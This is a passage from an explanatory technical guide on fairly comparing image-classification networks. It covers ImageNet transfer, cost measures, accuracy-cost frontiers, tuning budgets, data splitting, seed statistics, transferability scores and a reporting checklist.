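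With pretraining, the networks' scores were too close to rank reliably. The AUCs ranged from 0.853 to 0.866, and the 95% interval for a single network extended about 0.013 in each direction. ResNet-18 scored 0.862 and EfficientNet-B3 scored 0.853, although EfficientNet-B3's published ImageNet accuracy is almost 12 points higher. Without pretraining, the networks differed more, from 0.814 for MobileNetV2 to 0.866 for Inception-v3. Architecture clearly mattered in that case, but ImageNet accuracy did not predict which networks would do well.

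Ke and colleagues suspect that automated search fitted designs such as EfficientNet and MobileNet too closely to ImageNet. Their experiment can't establish this, because they trained every network for only three epochs with one learning rate. Unsuitable settings may have held some architectures back, as happened to ConvNeXt-Tiny in the endoscopy study described earlier.

Size doesn't explain all such failures. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports about 7,500 training runs with convolutional networks that all needed 340 to 400 million operations per image. The study covered 500 architectures, according to Fang and colleagues' summary. ImageNet accuracy predicted results on other datasets poorly when the networks were trained from scratch, and better when they started from ImageNet weights.

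### Why the studies disagree

One possible reason is the range of ImageNet scores. Suppose a network's score on a new dataset depends on its ImageNet accuracy as follows:

new score = a + b × ImageNet accuracy + noise

The correlation is then

r = bs / √(b²s² + σ²)

where s is the standard deviation of the ImageNet scores and σ is that of the noise. With invented values of b = 0.2 and σ = 0.8, the correlation is 0.89 if the ImageNet scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and 0.45 if it is only 2. The relationship is the same in both cases, but it is harder to see among networks that are close together. Fang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The trend looks strong when AlexNet and other early networks are included and becomes uncertain above 70%.

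A narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because the networks in the 2018 study also covered less than ten points. That study averaged over 12 datasets, which cancels some of the noise in each, while Fang and colleagues looked at each dataset separately. But they also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with their own setup and again found a strong correlation. They found no sign that the number of classes, the number of training images or the size of the networks was responsible.

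The images are therefore the most likely cause. The six practical datasets are further from ImageNet than the web datasets are, by a standard statistical measure. But visual distance is only a rough guide. Better ImageNet networks helped most with microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet, and barely helped with leaf photographs.

Fang and colleagues found that, for five of the six datasets, a network's average score on the other practical datasets helped predict its result even after they accounted for ImageNet accuracy. An engineer with medical or scientific images should therefore look for published comparisons on practical datasets as well as the ImageNet ranking.

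### The assumptions behind a general claim

Papers often treat a higher ImageNet score as progress in image classification as a whole. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical analysis of benchmarks, set out what that requires. They write the argument as

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with some assumptions A. To get from ImageNet to image classification in general, a researcher has to make three inferences:

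- Generalization means that the result holds for new images of the same kind. The test images must be numerous, independent of the models, and drawn independently from one source.
- Extrapolation means that it holds on other datasets and with other measures of performance.
- Conceptualization means that the benchmark captures what people mean by image classification. Its classes, images and scoring rule all have to be suitable, which is doubtful where a photograph shows several objects but has one label.

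Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the evidence supports inferences from ImageNet rankings much better than inferences from the scores. Accuracy drops sharply on new datasets, as it did on ImageNet-V2, but the models tend to keep the same order. Given the results for X-rays and eye images, it is reasonable to expect a ranking to hold on web photographs when the differences in accuracy are large, but doubtful when the differences are small or the images are specialised.

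An engineer choosing an architecture only needs the ranking to hold for the kind of image they work with, and can test that directly by trying a few candidates on those images.

### Other tasks and other qualities

The same network often serves as the first stage of a system that locates objects or searches for similar pictures. Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023), in *Battle of the Backbones*, compared pretrained networks on such tasks in more than 1,500 training runs. To combine results with different units, they expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average of all the networks on that task. A network's score therefore depends on which other networks are in the comparison.

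The rankings agreed well across tasks, with correlations typically above 0.8, so good results on one task were a useful sign for the others. ConvNeXt-Base came first overall and SwinV2-Base second, both with ImageNet-21k pretraining, followed by a ViT-Base trained on captioned images. The study compared downloadable weights with different pretraining data, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. The only model it included that was larger than ConvNeXt-Base was an image generator.

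Among three very small networks, EfficientNet-B0 performed best at classification and image search, but ResNet-18, the oldest of the three, performed best at detecting and outlining objects. When Goldblum and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks instead of freezing them, transformers improved much more on detection and segmentation than convolutional networks did. A comparison of frozen networks can therefore underrate a transformer that the engineer intends to fine-tune.

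An application may also need qualities that accuracy doesn't measure. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured nine properties of 326 networks on ImageNet classes. They included calibration (whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time), balance between classes, reliance on the background, and robustness to damaged images. For robustness they used a ratio:

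relative robustness = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on ordinary images

Dividing a network's accuracy on damaged images by its accuracy on clean ones stops it from appearing robust just because it is accurate, but the ratio can also make a weak network look better than a strong one. A network that drops from 60% to 50% has a ratio of 0.83, while one that drops from 84% to 63% has a ratio of 0.75 but still classifies more of the damaged images correctly. An engineer who expects blurred or noisy pictures should check both the ratio and the accuracy on damaged images.

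Many of the differences came from training. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k did better than ImageNet-1k ones on nearly every property, although the transformers became easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes designed to cause mistakes. Training on such attacks made networks harder to fool, but it lowered their accuracy and made it less even across classes. Starting from weights learned without labels and fine-tuning the whole network improved most properties but not calibration. Hesse and colleagues offer a combined score that lets users choose how much each property counts, so the top network depends on what they care about.

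### Testing an untrained network

A test on specialised images is useful only if it can tell good networks from bad ones. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, checked this by including untrained networks with random weights. One benchmark, RxRx3-core, contains microscope images of cells in which researchers have altered individual genes. A network scores well if it gives similar outputs for genes that the scientific literature links.

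Vision transformers with random weights did about as well as pretrained ones, and a single layer of random filters was competitive too. ResNets did poorly with or without pretraining. Because the gap between transformers and ResNets existed before training, the pretrained results alone don't show that transformers learn more from images. Svatko and colleagues found that the ResNets' outputs varied in only a few directions, which was associated with poor results on this measure.

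The test did pick out two networks trained on large private collections of cell images, which found about 1.5 times as many of the known links as the other networks. But it couldn't separate the publicly available networks from random ones.

Other biological benchmarks have included untrained networks as a baseline. When networks predicted gene activity from images of kidney cancer, the best untrained one reached a correlation of 0.12 with the measured values, compared with 0.37 for the best network trained on tissue images. For colon cancer the figures were 0.27 and 0.38. The trained networks scored almost the same on both cancers, but the colon cancer score reflects much less learning, because it is only 0.11 above the untrained baseline, compared with 0.25 for kidney cancer. Adding such a baseline takes little extra compute, as the network needs no pretraining.

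### Four measures of cost

If several architectures do equally well on the engineer's images, the engineer can choose one that needs less memory or computation. On the chest X-rays, pretrained EfficientNet-B0 came within 0.004 of ResNet-101, which has eleven times as many weights. Ke and colleagues also removed the final blocks of four pretrained networks, which made them 3.25 times as parameter-efficient on average with no significant loss of performance.

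Papers report cost in several ways:

- Parameters are the network's weights. They determine the size of the file. In 16-bit arithmetic each weight takes two bytes, so ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights take about 51 megabytes.
- Operations per image are the multiplications and additions needed to classify one image. The figures here count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Some software counts them as two, which doubles the total.
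- Throughput is the number of images processed per second on stated hardware and settings.
- Peak memory is the most memory the chip needs at any moment while running the network.

Wightman and colleagues measured all four for networks trained with A1. They used one V100 chip, 16-bit arithmetic and batches of 128 images:

| Network | Parameters | Operations | Images per second | Peak memory | Top-1 |
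|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 1.8 billion | 7,961 | 0.6 GB | 71.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 0.4 billion | 3,702 | 0.9 GB | 77.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 4.1 billion | 2,537 | 1.2 GB | 80.4% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 9.2 million | 1.0 billion | 1,787 | 1.3 GB | 80.4% |
| ViT-S | 22.0 million | 4.6 billion | 1,762 | 0.7 GB | 80.6% |
| RegNetY-4GF | 20.6 million | 4.0 billion | 1,691 | 1.6 GB | 81.5% |
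| RegNetY-8GF | 39.2 million | 8.1 billion | 1,122 | 2.1 GB | 82.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 million | 11.6 billion | 1,094 | 1.4 GB | 82.0% |
| ViT-B | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 771 | 1.5 GB | 80.4% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.0 million | 4.2 billion | 561 | 5.1 GB | 81.6% |

ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4 need almost the same number of operations, but ResNet-50 is 4.5 times as fast and uses less than a quarter of the memory. EfficientNet-B2 matches ResNet-50's accuracy with a quarter of the operations and about a third of the parameters, yet it is 30% slower. EfficientNet-B2 would therefore rank above ResNet-50 in a table that listed only operations or parameters, but below it in one that listed only speed.

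Despite these disagreements, parameter count, operations and memory usually rank networks in a similar order. Across the 326 networks that Hesse and colleagues compared, the rank correlations between these measures were all above 0.85, though the comparison didn't include measured speed. A network with 500 million weights nearly always needs more operations and memory than one with 5 million. But the measures can disagree about two networks of similar size, which is usually the choice an engineer faces.

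Hesse and colleagues also warn against relying on parameter counts alone, citing Dehghani and colleagues' 2021 paper *The Efficiency Misnomer*. A network that uses the same weights in several layers has few parameters but still has to do the arithmetic for every layer. A network that sends each image through only some of its weights has many parameters but does comparatively few operations.

### Why equal operation counts give unequal speeds

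Multiplying operations per image by throughput gives the rate at which the chip does useful arithmetic, about 10.4 trillion operations per second for ResNet-50 and 2.4 trillion for EfficientNet-B4. The ResNet-50 rate shows that the chip can calculate much faster than it does with EfficientNet-B4, so something other than arithmetic must be limiting its speed. The most likely cause is memory traffic, the movement of values between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units.

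The type of layer determines how much arithmetic the chip can do with each value it moves. Take a layer with 3-by-3 filters that turns 256 feature maps into 256 new ones. At each position, an ordinary convolution needs

3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 operations

It reads about 256 values and writes 256, if each value is read only once and the weights are ignored. That is 1,152 operations per value moved. EfficientNet relies on filters that each process a single feature map, which need

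3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 operations

The second layer moves as many values as the first but does only 4.5 operations for each. It needs 1/256 of the arithmetic but won't run anywhere near 256 times as fast, because a chip like the V100 can do on the order of a hundred operations in the time it takes to move one value.

Higher resolution adds to the memory traffic. EfficientNet-B4 takes 380-pixel images and ResNet-50 takes 224-pixel ones, so EfficientNet-B4 processes 2.9 times as many pixels per image and its early feature maps are correspondingly large. These feature maps also help explain the difference in peak memory. EfficientNet-B4's weights take about 38 megabytes, less than 1% of the 5.1 gigabytes it needs. Most of the rest holds feature maps for the 128 images in the batch.

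Throughput doesn't measure latency, the delay in processing a single image. At 2,537 images per second, ResNet-50 takes about 50 milliseconds to process a batch of 128. That averages 0.4 milliseconds per image, but no single image is finished that quickly. A doorbell camera processes one image at a time and needs low latency, which an engineer has to measure with a batch of one. A network with many small layers can be slow in that test because each layer takes time to start, however little work it does.

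Test settings can affect measured speed as much as the choice of network does. The DeiT paper reported 292 images per second for DeiT-B on a V100, while the table above lists 771, or 2.6 times as many, for the same design on the same type of chip. The difference probably comes from 16-bit arithmetic and different software. Comparing speeds from different papers can therefore make one network look much faster than another even when their designs are identical.

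### The accuracy–cost frontier

A network is on the accuracy–cost frontier if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both accuracy and cost and better on one of them. Any network off the frontier has a rival that is preferable on those two measures. For the ten networks in the table, the frontier depends on the measure of cost:

| Measure of cost | Networks on the frontier, cheapest first |
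|---|---|
| Throughput | ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50, ViT-S, RegNetY-4GF, RegNetY-8GF |
| Operations | EfficientNet-B0, EfficientNet-B2, RegNetY-4GF, EfficientNet-B4, RegNetY-8GF |
| Parameters | EfficientNet-B0, EfficientNet-B2, EfficientNet-B4, RegNetY-8GF |
| Peak memory | ResNet-18, ViT-S, ResNet-152, RegNetY-8GF |

RegNetY-8GF is on all four frontiers only because it is the most accurate of the ten models. ResNet-50 is on the frontier for speed but none of the others. An engineer who needs at least 1,500 images per second on this chip would choose RegNetY-4GF, with 81.5% accuracy. An engineer limited to one gigabyte of memory would choose ViT-S, with 80.6%.

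Errors in the accuracy scores can change which networks are on the frontier. ViT-S is on the speed frontier because it leads ResNet-50 by 0.2 points, which a new seed could reverse. A1 also understates the accuracy of EfficientNet-B4, whose published 82.9% would make it the most accurate network in the table and put it on the frontier for speed and memory. It is safer to include networks within about half a point of the frontier on the shortlist.

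Goldblum and colleagues measured speed on an Nvidia RTX A5000 and found a correlation of −0.41 between throughput and average performance. Faster networks tended to do worse, but there were many exceptions, so a slower network isn't necessarily better.

In *Which Transformer to Favor*, Nauen, Palacio and colleagues (2023) trained and tested dozens of transformers under the same conditions and used the frontier to compare them. The plain ViT remained on the frontier for several measures of efficiency, although many of its rivals had been designed to be more efficient. They also found that a larger network was generally a better use of resources than larger images.

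For current networks, timm's speed files are more convenient than individual papers. An engineer can combine them with timm's accuracy files to plot a speed-accuracy frontier, matching entries by image size as well as model name so that a speed measured at 224 pixels isn't paired with an accuracy measured at 288.

The files can narrow the choice to a few networks, but their ranking may change on a phone or another company's chip. The last step is to time those few on the device that will run them, with the intended image size, batch size, number format and software.

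## Running and reporting a fair comparison

Published scores can narrow the choice to a few networks, but the engineer still has to find out which one works best on their own images. A small experiment can answer that if every candidate gets the same chance:

1. Write down the decision: the device, the speed limit, the measure of accuracy, and the smallest gain that would justify a more expensive network.
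2. Draw up a shortlist and time each network on the device. An ordinary network runs equally fast before and after training, so the slow ones can drop out at once.
3. Split the images into training, validation and test sets by source, so that related images stay together.
4. Match the pretraining of the candidates, or declare how it differs.
5. Try the same number of training settings for each network and choose the best on the validation images.
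6. Retrain each network with its best setting and several new seeds.
7. Use the test set once, at the end.
8. If the leading networks are closer together than the margin from step 1, choose the cheapest.

### Choosing the candidates

The shortlist should include an older network with a modern training recipe, such as a ResNet-50 with recent weights. A newer design that can't beat it on the engineer's images isn't worth extra resources. A ResNet-50 trained with its original recipe would be too easy to beat.

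If the licence, privacy rules and speed limit allow it, the shortlist should also include a large general-purpose model with only its last layer retrained. This takes little effort and can be hard to beat. *Quick-Tune* (Pineda Arango, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) compared DINOv2, which has a billion weights, with an automated search over 24 smaller networks and their training settings. With four hours per dataset, DINOv2's average shortfall from the best known result was 0.081, 0.067 and 0.081 on three collections of datasets, compared with 0.072, 0.039 and 0.042 for the search.

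The experiments also showed that a high ImageNet score doesn't guarantee better results without tuning. With default settings, the transformer BEiT-L and a tiny convolutional network called DLA had almost the same shortfall on the largest datasets, 0.225 and 0.219. BEiT-L has over 200 times as many weights and, by the paper's figures, is 18 points more accurate on ImageNet. Each run had 16 hours on one older graphics card, which may have put BEiT-L at a disadvantage.

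### Splitting the images by source

Cells cropped from one microscope image share its lighting and focus. If these crops are split between the training and test sets, a network can score well by recognising the image instead of the cell. The engineer should therefore put all images from one source, such as a patient, camera or production batch, in the same set.

Yang and colleagues did this in the endoscopy study described earlier, with 30 patients for training, 6 for validation and 7 for testing. Three classes appeared in only one patient's video, so the team left them out of the main score. The test set has 6,423 frames, but frames from one patient resemble each other and carry less information than independent images would. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much less:

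effective number of images = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

n is the total number of images, m is the number per source, and r is the correlation between results on images from the same source. With 918 frames per patient and an assumed correlation of only 0.1, the 6,423 frames give about as much information as 69 independent images, so adding patients would help much more than adding frames from the same patients.

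The engineer can also estimate in advance how many independent test images the comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap g with McNemar's test,

n ≈ d × (2.8 / g)²

where d is the share of images on which exactly one of the two networks is right. If d is 10% and the smallest gap that matters is one point, the answer is about 7,800 images. With far fewer, the comparison will probably end in a statistical tie.

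### Matching the pretraining

A comparison of architectures works best with networks that one team pretrained in the same way on the same data. For example, *Effects of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition* (2026), a study of microscope images from wastewater treatment, compares ConvNeXt and ViT networks, both pretrained with DINOv3. It also includes ConvNeXts pretrained on ImageNet labels, which separates the effect of the pretraining from that of the architecture.

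Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*. They compared a convolutional network and a transformer for 3D scans, each pretrained with the same five methods on the same data, by fine-tuning all ten versions for 14 medical tasks. The convolutional network ranked higher in 57 of the 70 matched comparisons. That is good evidence of a general advantage under this training procedure, but a study with only one task and one pretraining method could easily have found the opposite.

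If matched weights don't exist, an extra run can rule out some of the other differences. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compares networks that take different image sizes. It adds a run of ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny with the same image size, batch size and pixel scaling as MedSigLIP, a model for medical images, so those three settings can't explain any remaining gap between the two. The study used only one seed, though, so a small gap could still be chance.

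### Tuning the baseline too

Unequal tuning can reverse a comparison. Brigato, Barz and colleagues (*Tune It or Don't Use It*, 2021) tested eight methods designed for small datasets against ordinary training on six datasets, four of which had only 500 to 600 training images. For every method and dataset, they tried 100 or 250 settings, stopped weak runs early and chose the best setting on validation images. They then trained ten networks with that setting on the combined training and validation images and measured their accuracy on separate test images.

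Ordinary training averaged 67.9% across the six datasets. Only one of the eight specialised methods beat it, with 68.7%, and the next best reached 64.9%.

Earlier papers had found clear advantages for the specialised methods because their baselines were weak. In three similar experiments, the published scores for ordinary training were about 6, 12 and 18 points lower than those Brigato and colleagues obtained. For the specialised methods in the same papers, the published and new scores differed by only about 0.5, 2 and 5 points. The earlier researchers had apparently put much more work into tuning their own methods than the baselines.

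*Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), a follow-up study with 30 repetitions, measured the effect of tuning. With default settings, ordinary training averaged 57.7% and did worse than every specialised method. Tuning raised its average by about 13 points, and most of the specialised methods no longer beat it.

The engineer should tune learning rate and weight decay first, and vary them together. Brigato and colleagues found that the best combinations tended to pair a higher learning rate with a lower weight decay, so tuning one while fixing the other can miss them. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) fine-tuned networks with a simple grid of 20 settings, combining four learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 with five weight decays from 0 to 0.001. The right range depends on the architecture and optimizer, so if a network does best at the edge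 of the grid, the engineer should extend the grid and give the other networks the same number of extra runs.

### A budget of 100 runs

With four architectures, 20 settings each and five final seeds each, the comparison takes

4 × 20 + 4 × 5 = 100 runs

If one run takes two hours on one chip, that is 200 hours, or about a day on eight chips.

Most of the cost is in tuning, so that is the first place to save. The engineer can train all 20 settings for 10% of the planned epochs, continue the best five to 40% and finish only the best two. For each architecture, this costs

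20 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.7 full runs

instead of 20. The next saving is to run the final seeds only for the two architectures that did best on the validation images:

| Plan | Tuning | Final seeds | Total, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Stop weak settings early | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Also limit the final seeds to two architectures | 19 | 10 | 29 |

Early stopping favours settings that learn quickly. Some architectures need longer training to perform well, so it is safer to use early stopping to compare settings within one architecture than to rule out whole architectures. Brigato and colleagues let every run train for at least 10 to 50 epochs, depending on the dataset, before considering whether to stop it.

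If 29 runs are still too many, the engineer can drop a candidate or halve the number of settings tried for every candidate. With normally distributed scores, going from 20 settings to 10 lowers the expected best score by about a third of a standard deviation. The loss is larger for networks that are sensitive to their settings. Trying fewer settings for only the baseline would also save runs but would bring back the problem that Brigato and colleagues found.

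An engineer who only wants a good model can let software divide the budget. The *Quick-Tune* method trains one combination of network and settings for an epoch, predicts how the accuracy of every combination would change with more training, and continues with the one that has the largest predicted improvement for the training time it needs. The predictions are based on about 20,000 earlier fine-tuning runs. This finds accurate models quickly, but it spends most of the budget on networks that look promising early, so the results aren't a fair comparison of architectures.

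### A real case: single-cell images

LIVECell is a public collection of 5,239 microscope images, and the task is to identify which of eight cell lines a single cell belongs to. In 2025, Fiore and colleagues reported a large advantage for convolutional networks on this task and argued that local filters suit such images better than attention does. Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) suspected that the advantage came from unequal pretraining and re-examined the claim in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*.

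They split the cells by source image and fine-tuned six pretrained networks with the same settings and three seeds each. They measured speed on an Nvidia A100 chip, in batches of 64 and one image at a time:

| Network | Accuracy | Images per second | Time for a single image |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 91.35% ± 0.18 | 1,670 | 18.4 ms |
| ViT-S/8 | 91.27% ± 0.16 | 2,150 | 4.4 ms |
| EVA-02 | 91.03% ± 0.14 | 1,320 | 9.4 ms |
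| ViT-B/16 | 90.5% ± 0.5 | 3,490 | 4.3 ms |
| ViT-S/16 | 90.4% ± 0.4 | 7,380 | 4.3 ms |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90.00% ± 0.19 | 5,960 | 7.8 ms |

The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds. The best convolutional network and the best transformer are only 0.08 points apart.

To measure the effect of pretraining, Graemer and Di Caprio also trained two of the networks from random weights:

| Network | Random weights | Pretrained | Gain in points |
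|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 87.99% | 91.35% | 3.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 90.5% | 2.7 |

The two architectures differ by less than a point in either column. But comparing the pretrained EfficientNet-B5 with the randomly initialised ViT-B/16 would put the convolutional network about 3.6 points ahead, and the opposite mismatch would put the transformer 2.5 points ahead. The randomly initialised networks could train for up to 200 epochs and the pretrained ones for only 50, so the gains from pretraining are unlikely to be due to the random networks having too little training time.

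This shows that unequal pretraining could produce a large false advantage. The paper doesn't list the scores that Fiore and colleagues reported, so it's unclear how much of the earlier result unequal pretraining explains.

The new comparison isn't fully matched either. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet-22k, and the two ViT-S networks were trained on ImageNet-1k without labels. For the other three, the paper gives timm names without the part after the dot, which identifies the weights, so readers can't be sure which ones the team used. The team also used the same learning rate for all six networks, which may have suited some better than others.

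A borrowed setting can lower accuracy, as it did with EVA-02. The model's published fine-tuning recipe multiplies the learning rate by 0.7 for each step from the last layer towards the first. Ten layers before the last, the rate is 3% of its full value, which helps preserve what the early layers learned in pretraining. On the cell images, this lowered accuracy from 91.03% to 90.51%, while a milder factor of 0.85 gave 91.1%. Graemer and Di Caprio think the early layers needed to change more because grey microscope images look very different from ordinary photographs.

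Distillation raised the small EfficientNet-B0 from 90.0% to 91.5% with one EfficientNet-B5 as the teacher, and to 92.4% with the averaged outputs of three. The second result is higher than that of every network in the table, and the distilled network is as fast as before. This doesn't show that EfficientNet-B0 is the best architecture, because the team didn't distil the teachers into any other network. ViT-S/16 is faster on this chip and might have gained as much.

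The best choice depends on the decision from step 1. If gaps under half a point don't matter and the lab won't use distillation, ViT-S/8 is the fastest of the three leading networks, especially for single images. A lab that must process 5,000 images per second can use only ViT-S/16 or EfficientNet-B0, and the distilled EfficientNet-B0 is the most accurate option.

### What three seeds can show

If two architectures each have k runs and their scores have a standard deviation of s between seeds, an ordinary t-test needs a gap of at least

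t × s × √(2 / k)

to reach significance. The multiplier t is 2.78 for three runs each, 2.31 for five and 2.10 for ten. With s at 0.2 points, as for several of the cell networks, the smallest significant gap is 0.45 points with three seeds, 0.29 with five and 0.19 with ten.

Three seeds are therefore enough to detect the gains from pretraining, which are several times larger than 0.45 points, but too few to tell whether EfficientNet-B5 or ViT-S/8 is better. An unpaired calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.3 to +0.5 points for the gap between them. Graemer and Di Caprio paired the runs by seed, and their result corresponds to a much narrower interval, about −0.02 to +0.18. It is narrower because the gap was almost the same for all three seeds, which may be luck, since the same seed sets different starting weights in the two designs. Both intervals include zero, and both suggest that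 a gap above half a point is unlikely.

The drop in performance from EVA-02's published setting is less certain than the gains from pretraining. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 points, but the drops in the other two measures were not.

All the runs used the same split of the images and the same learning rate, so even with more seeds, the standard deviations wouldn't show how the ranking might change with other test images or better tuning.

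### Claims of outperformance in medical imaging

Christodoulou and colleagues found that more than 80% of the papers on classification and segmentation (outlining structures such as tumours) at the 2023 MICCAI conference claimed to outperform earlier methods. But only 10% of the segmentation papers supported their conclusions with a significance test.

To judge the claims, the researchers estimated the probability that the runner-up is really at least as good as the winner, given the reported results. Suppose two classifiers score 80% and 79% on 500 images, and both are right on the same 75% of the images. The winner alone is then right on 25 images and the runner-up alone on 20. If nothing else is known about the methods, the probability that the runner-up is at least as good is about 23%. With the same percentages on 4,000 images, it falls to about 2%.

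This probability was above 5% for 53% of the segmentation papers and above 30% for 25%, compared with the 86% and 58% given earlier for classification. Only 131 segmentation papers and 43 of the 126 classification papers examined gave enough detail for the calculation, so the classification percentages are shares of those 43. Segmentation did better even though its median test set had only 62 images, because a score for how well an outline fits carries more information than a right or wrong answer.

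A high probability means only that the test can't support the claim, not that the method is worse than its rival. The estimates don't account for unequal tuning or repeated use of the test set, both of which would weaken the claims further.

### Predicting the best model without training it

Fine-tuning is the most compute-intensive part of a comparison, so researchers have developed scores meant to predict its outcome. Typically, the engineer runs some labelled images through each frozen network once. The score then measures how well the network's outputs separate the classes, or how well a simple model could predict the labels from those outputs.

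Researchers judge a score by how well its ranking agrees with the ranking after fine-tuning. A common measure is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2.

Singh and colleagues examined the standard test for these scores, which uses 11 older convolutional networks. On a version of τ that gives more weight to the best networks, LogME, the most successful score, averaged 0.57, while a fixed list that mostly put larger networks first and ignored the images averaged 0.91. When the team removed the larger versions so that only one network per family remained, no score was reliable across datasets. Engineers usually need help with that choice, between different designs of similar size.

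Results on medical images are weaker still. For the five classification and regression tasks in their benchmark, Tang and colleagues found a τ of only 0.05 to 0.11 for LogME, which means that 53% to 55% of pairs were in the right order. Their own method, InsightRank, reached 0.35, or about 68% of pairs. But its shortlist of three networks out of 23 missed the best one on all five tasks. Random shortlists would do that about half the time:

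(20 / 23)⁵ ≈ 0.50

The method was more useful for segmentation. Its shortlist contained the best network on four of nine tasks, compared with about one expected from random picks. On seven of the nine tasks, training only the shortlisted networks cut the recorded computing time from 1,820 hours to 258.

The scores can also be unstable. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes to the sample of target images changed the predicted rankings. Which score works better also depends on the data. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022), one score consistently beat another on a set of street scenes but lost to it on a different dataset. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) adds that most scores assume the engineer will fine-tune the whole network, so they may mislead someone who plans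 to train only the last layer.

For classification, then, these scores are no substitute for a small tuning experiment. Pineda Arango and colleagues found that searching over networks and settings together gave better results than picking a network with LogME or a similar score and then tuning it.

### A reporting checklist

Authors can use this list before they submit a paper, and reviewers can use it to find what is missing. The items on pretraining, splitting, fine-tuning and cost largely follow Graemer and Di Caprio's recommendations.

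- **Weights:** the full name of each set of pretrained weights, the pretraining data and any teacher network.
- **Split:** what counts as one source, how many sources each set contains, and any classes left out.
- **Training:** the epochs, optimizer, augmentation, image size and patch size, and which layers the team trained.
- **Tuning:** the range of settings and the number tried for each network, including the baseline, and which images decided the choice.
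- **Seeds:** the number of runs, their mean and their standard deviation, with a reason for any missing run. Yang and colleagues, for example, disclose that they dropped one seed because a variant didn't finish training.
- **Test:** how often the team used the test set, and an interval for each important gap.
- **Agreement:** for each important pair of networks, how many test images only one of them got right.
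- **Errors:** the accuracy for each class, and calibration if users will rely on the network's confidence.
- **Cost:** parameters, operations, speed and peak memory, with the hardware, batch size and number format.
- **Files:** the code, the list of images in each set and every network's prediction for each test image.

The predictions take the least effort to provide and are one of the most useful items, because they let anyone run a paired test later. A reviewer with little time can start by checking the size of the gap, the number of test images and how much tuning the baseline received. Christodoulou and colleagues provide tables that give a rough probability that the claim is false, based on the first two.

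### Whether fairness is affordable

Most teams can't make a comparison fully equal. They can't afford to pretrain every candidate on the same large dataset, and no budget is large enough to find the best possible training recipe for each architecture.

Teams could fix much of the unfairness in published comparisons with little or no extra computing. A team that tries 50 settings for its own network and 3 for the baseline could instead try 26 for each without adding any runs. Splitting the data by source, saving the test set for the end and publishing the predictions also take almost no extra computing.

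A team that can't afford to repeat the pretraining can make a narrower claim by reporting which downloadable weights worked best on its images after trying 20 settings for each. That is often all an engineer needs to know, and the result stays valid even if another team later finds a better training recipe for the losing architecture.
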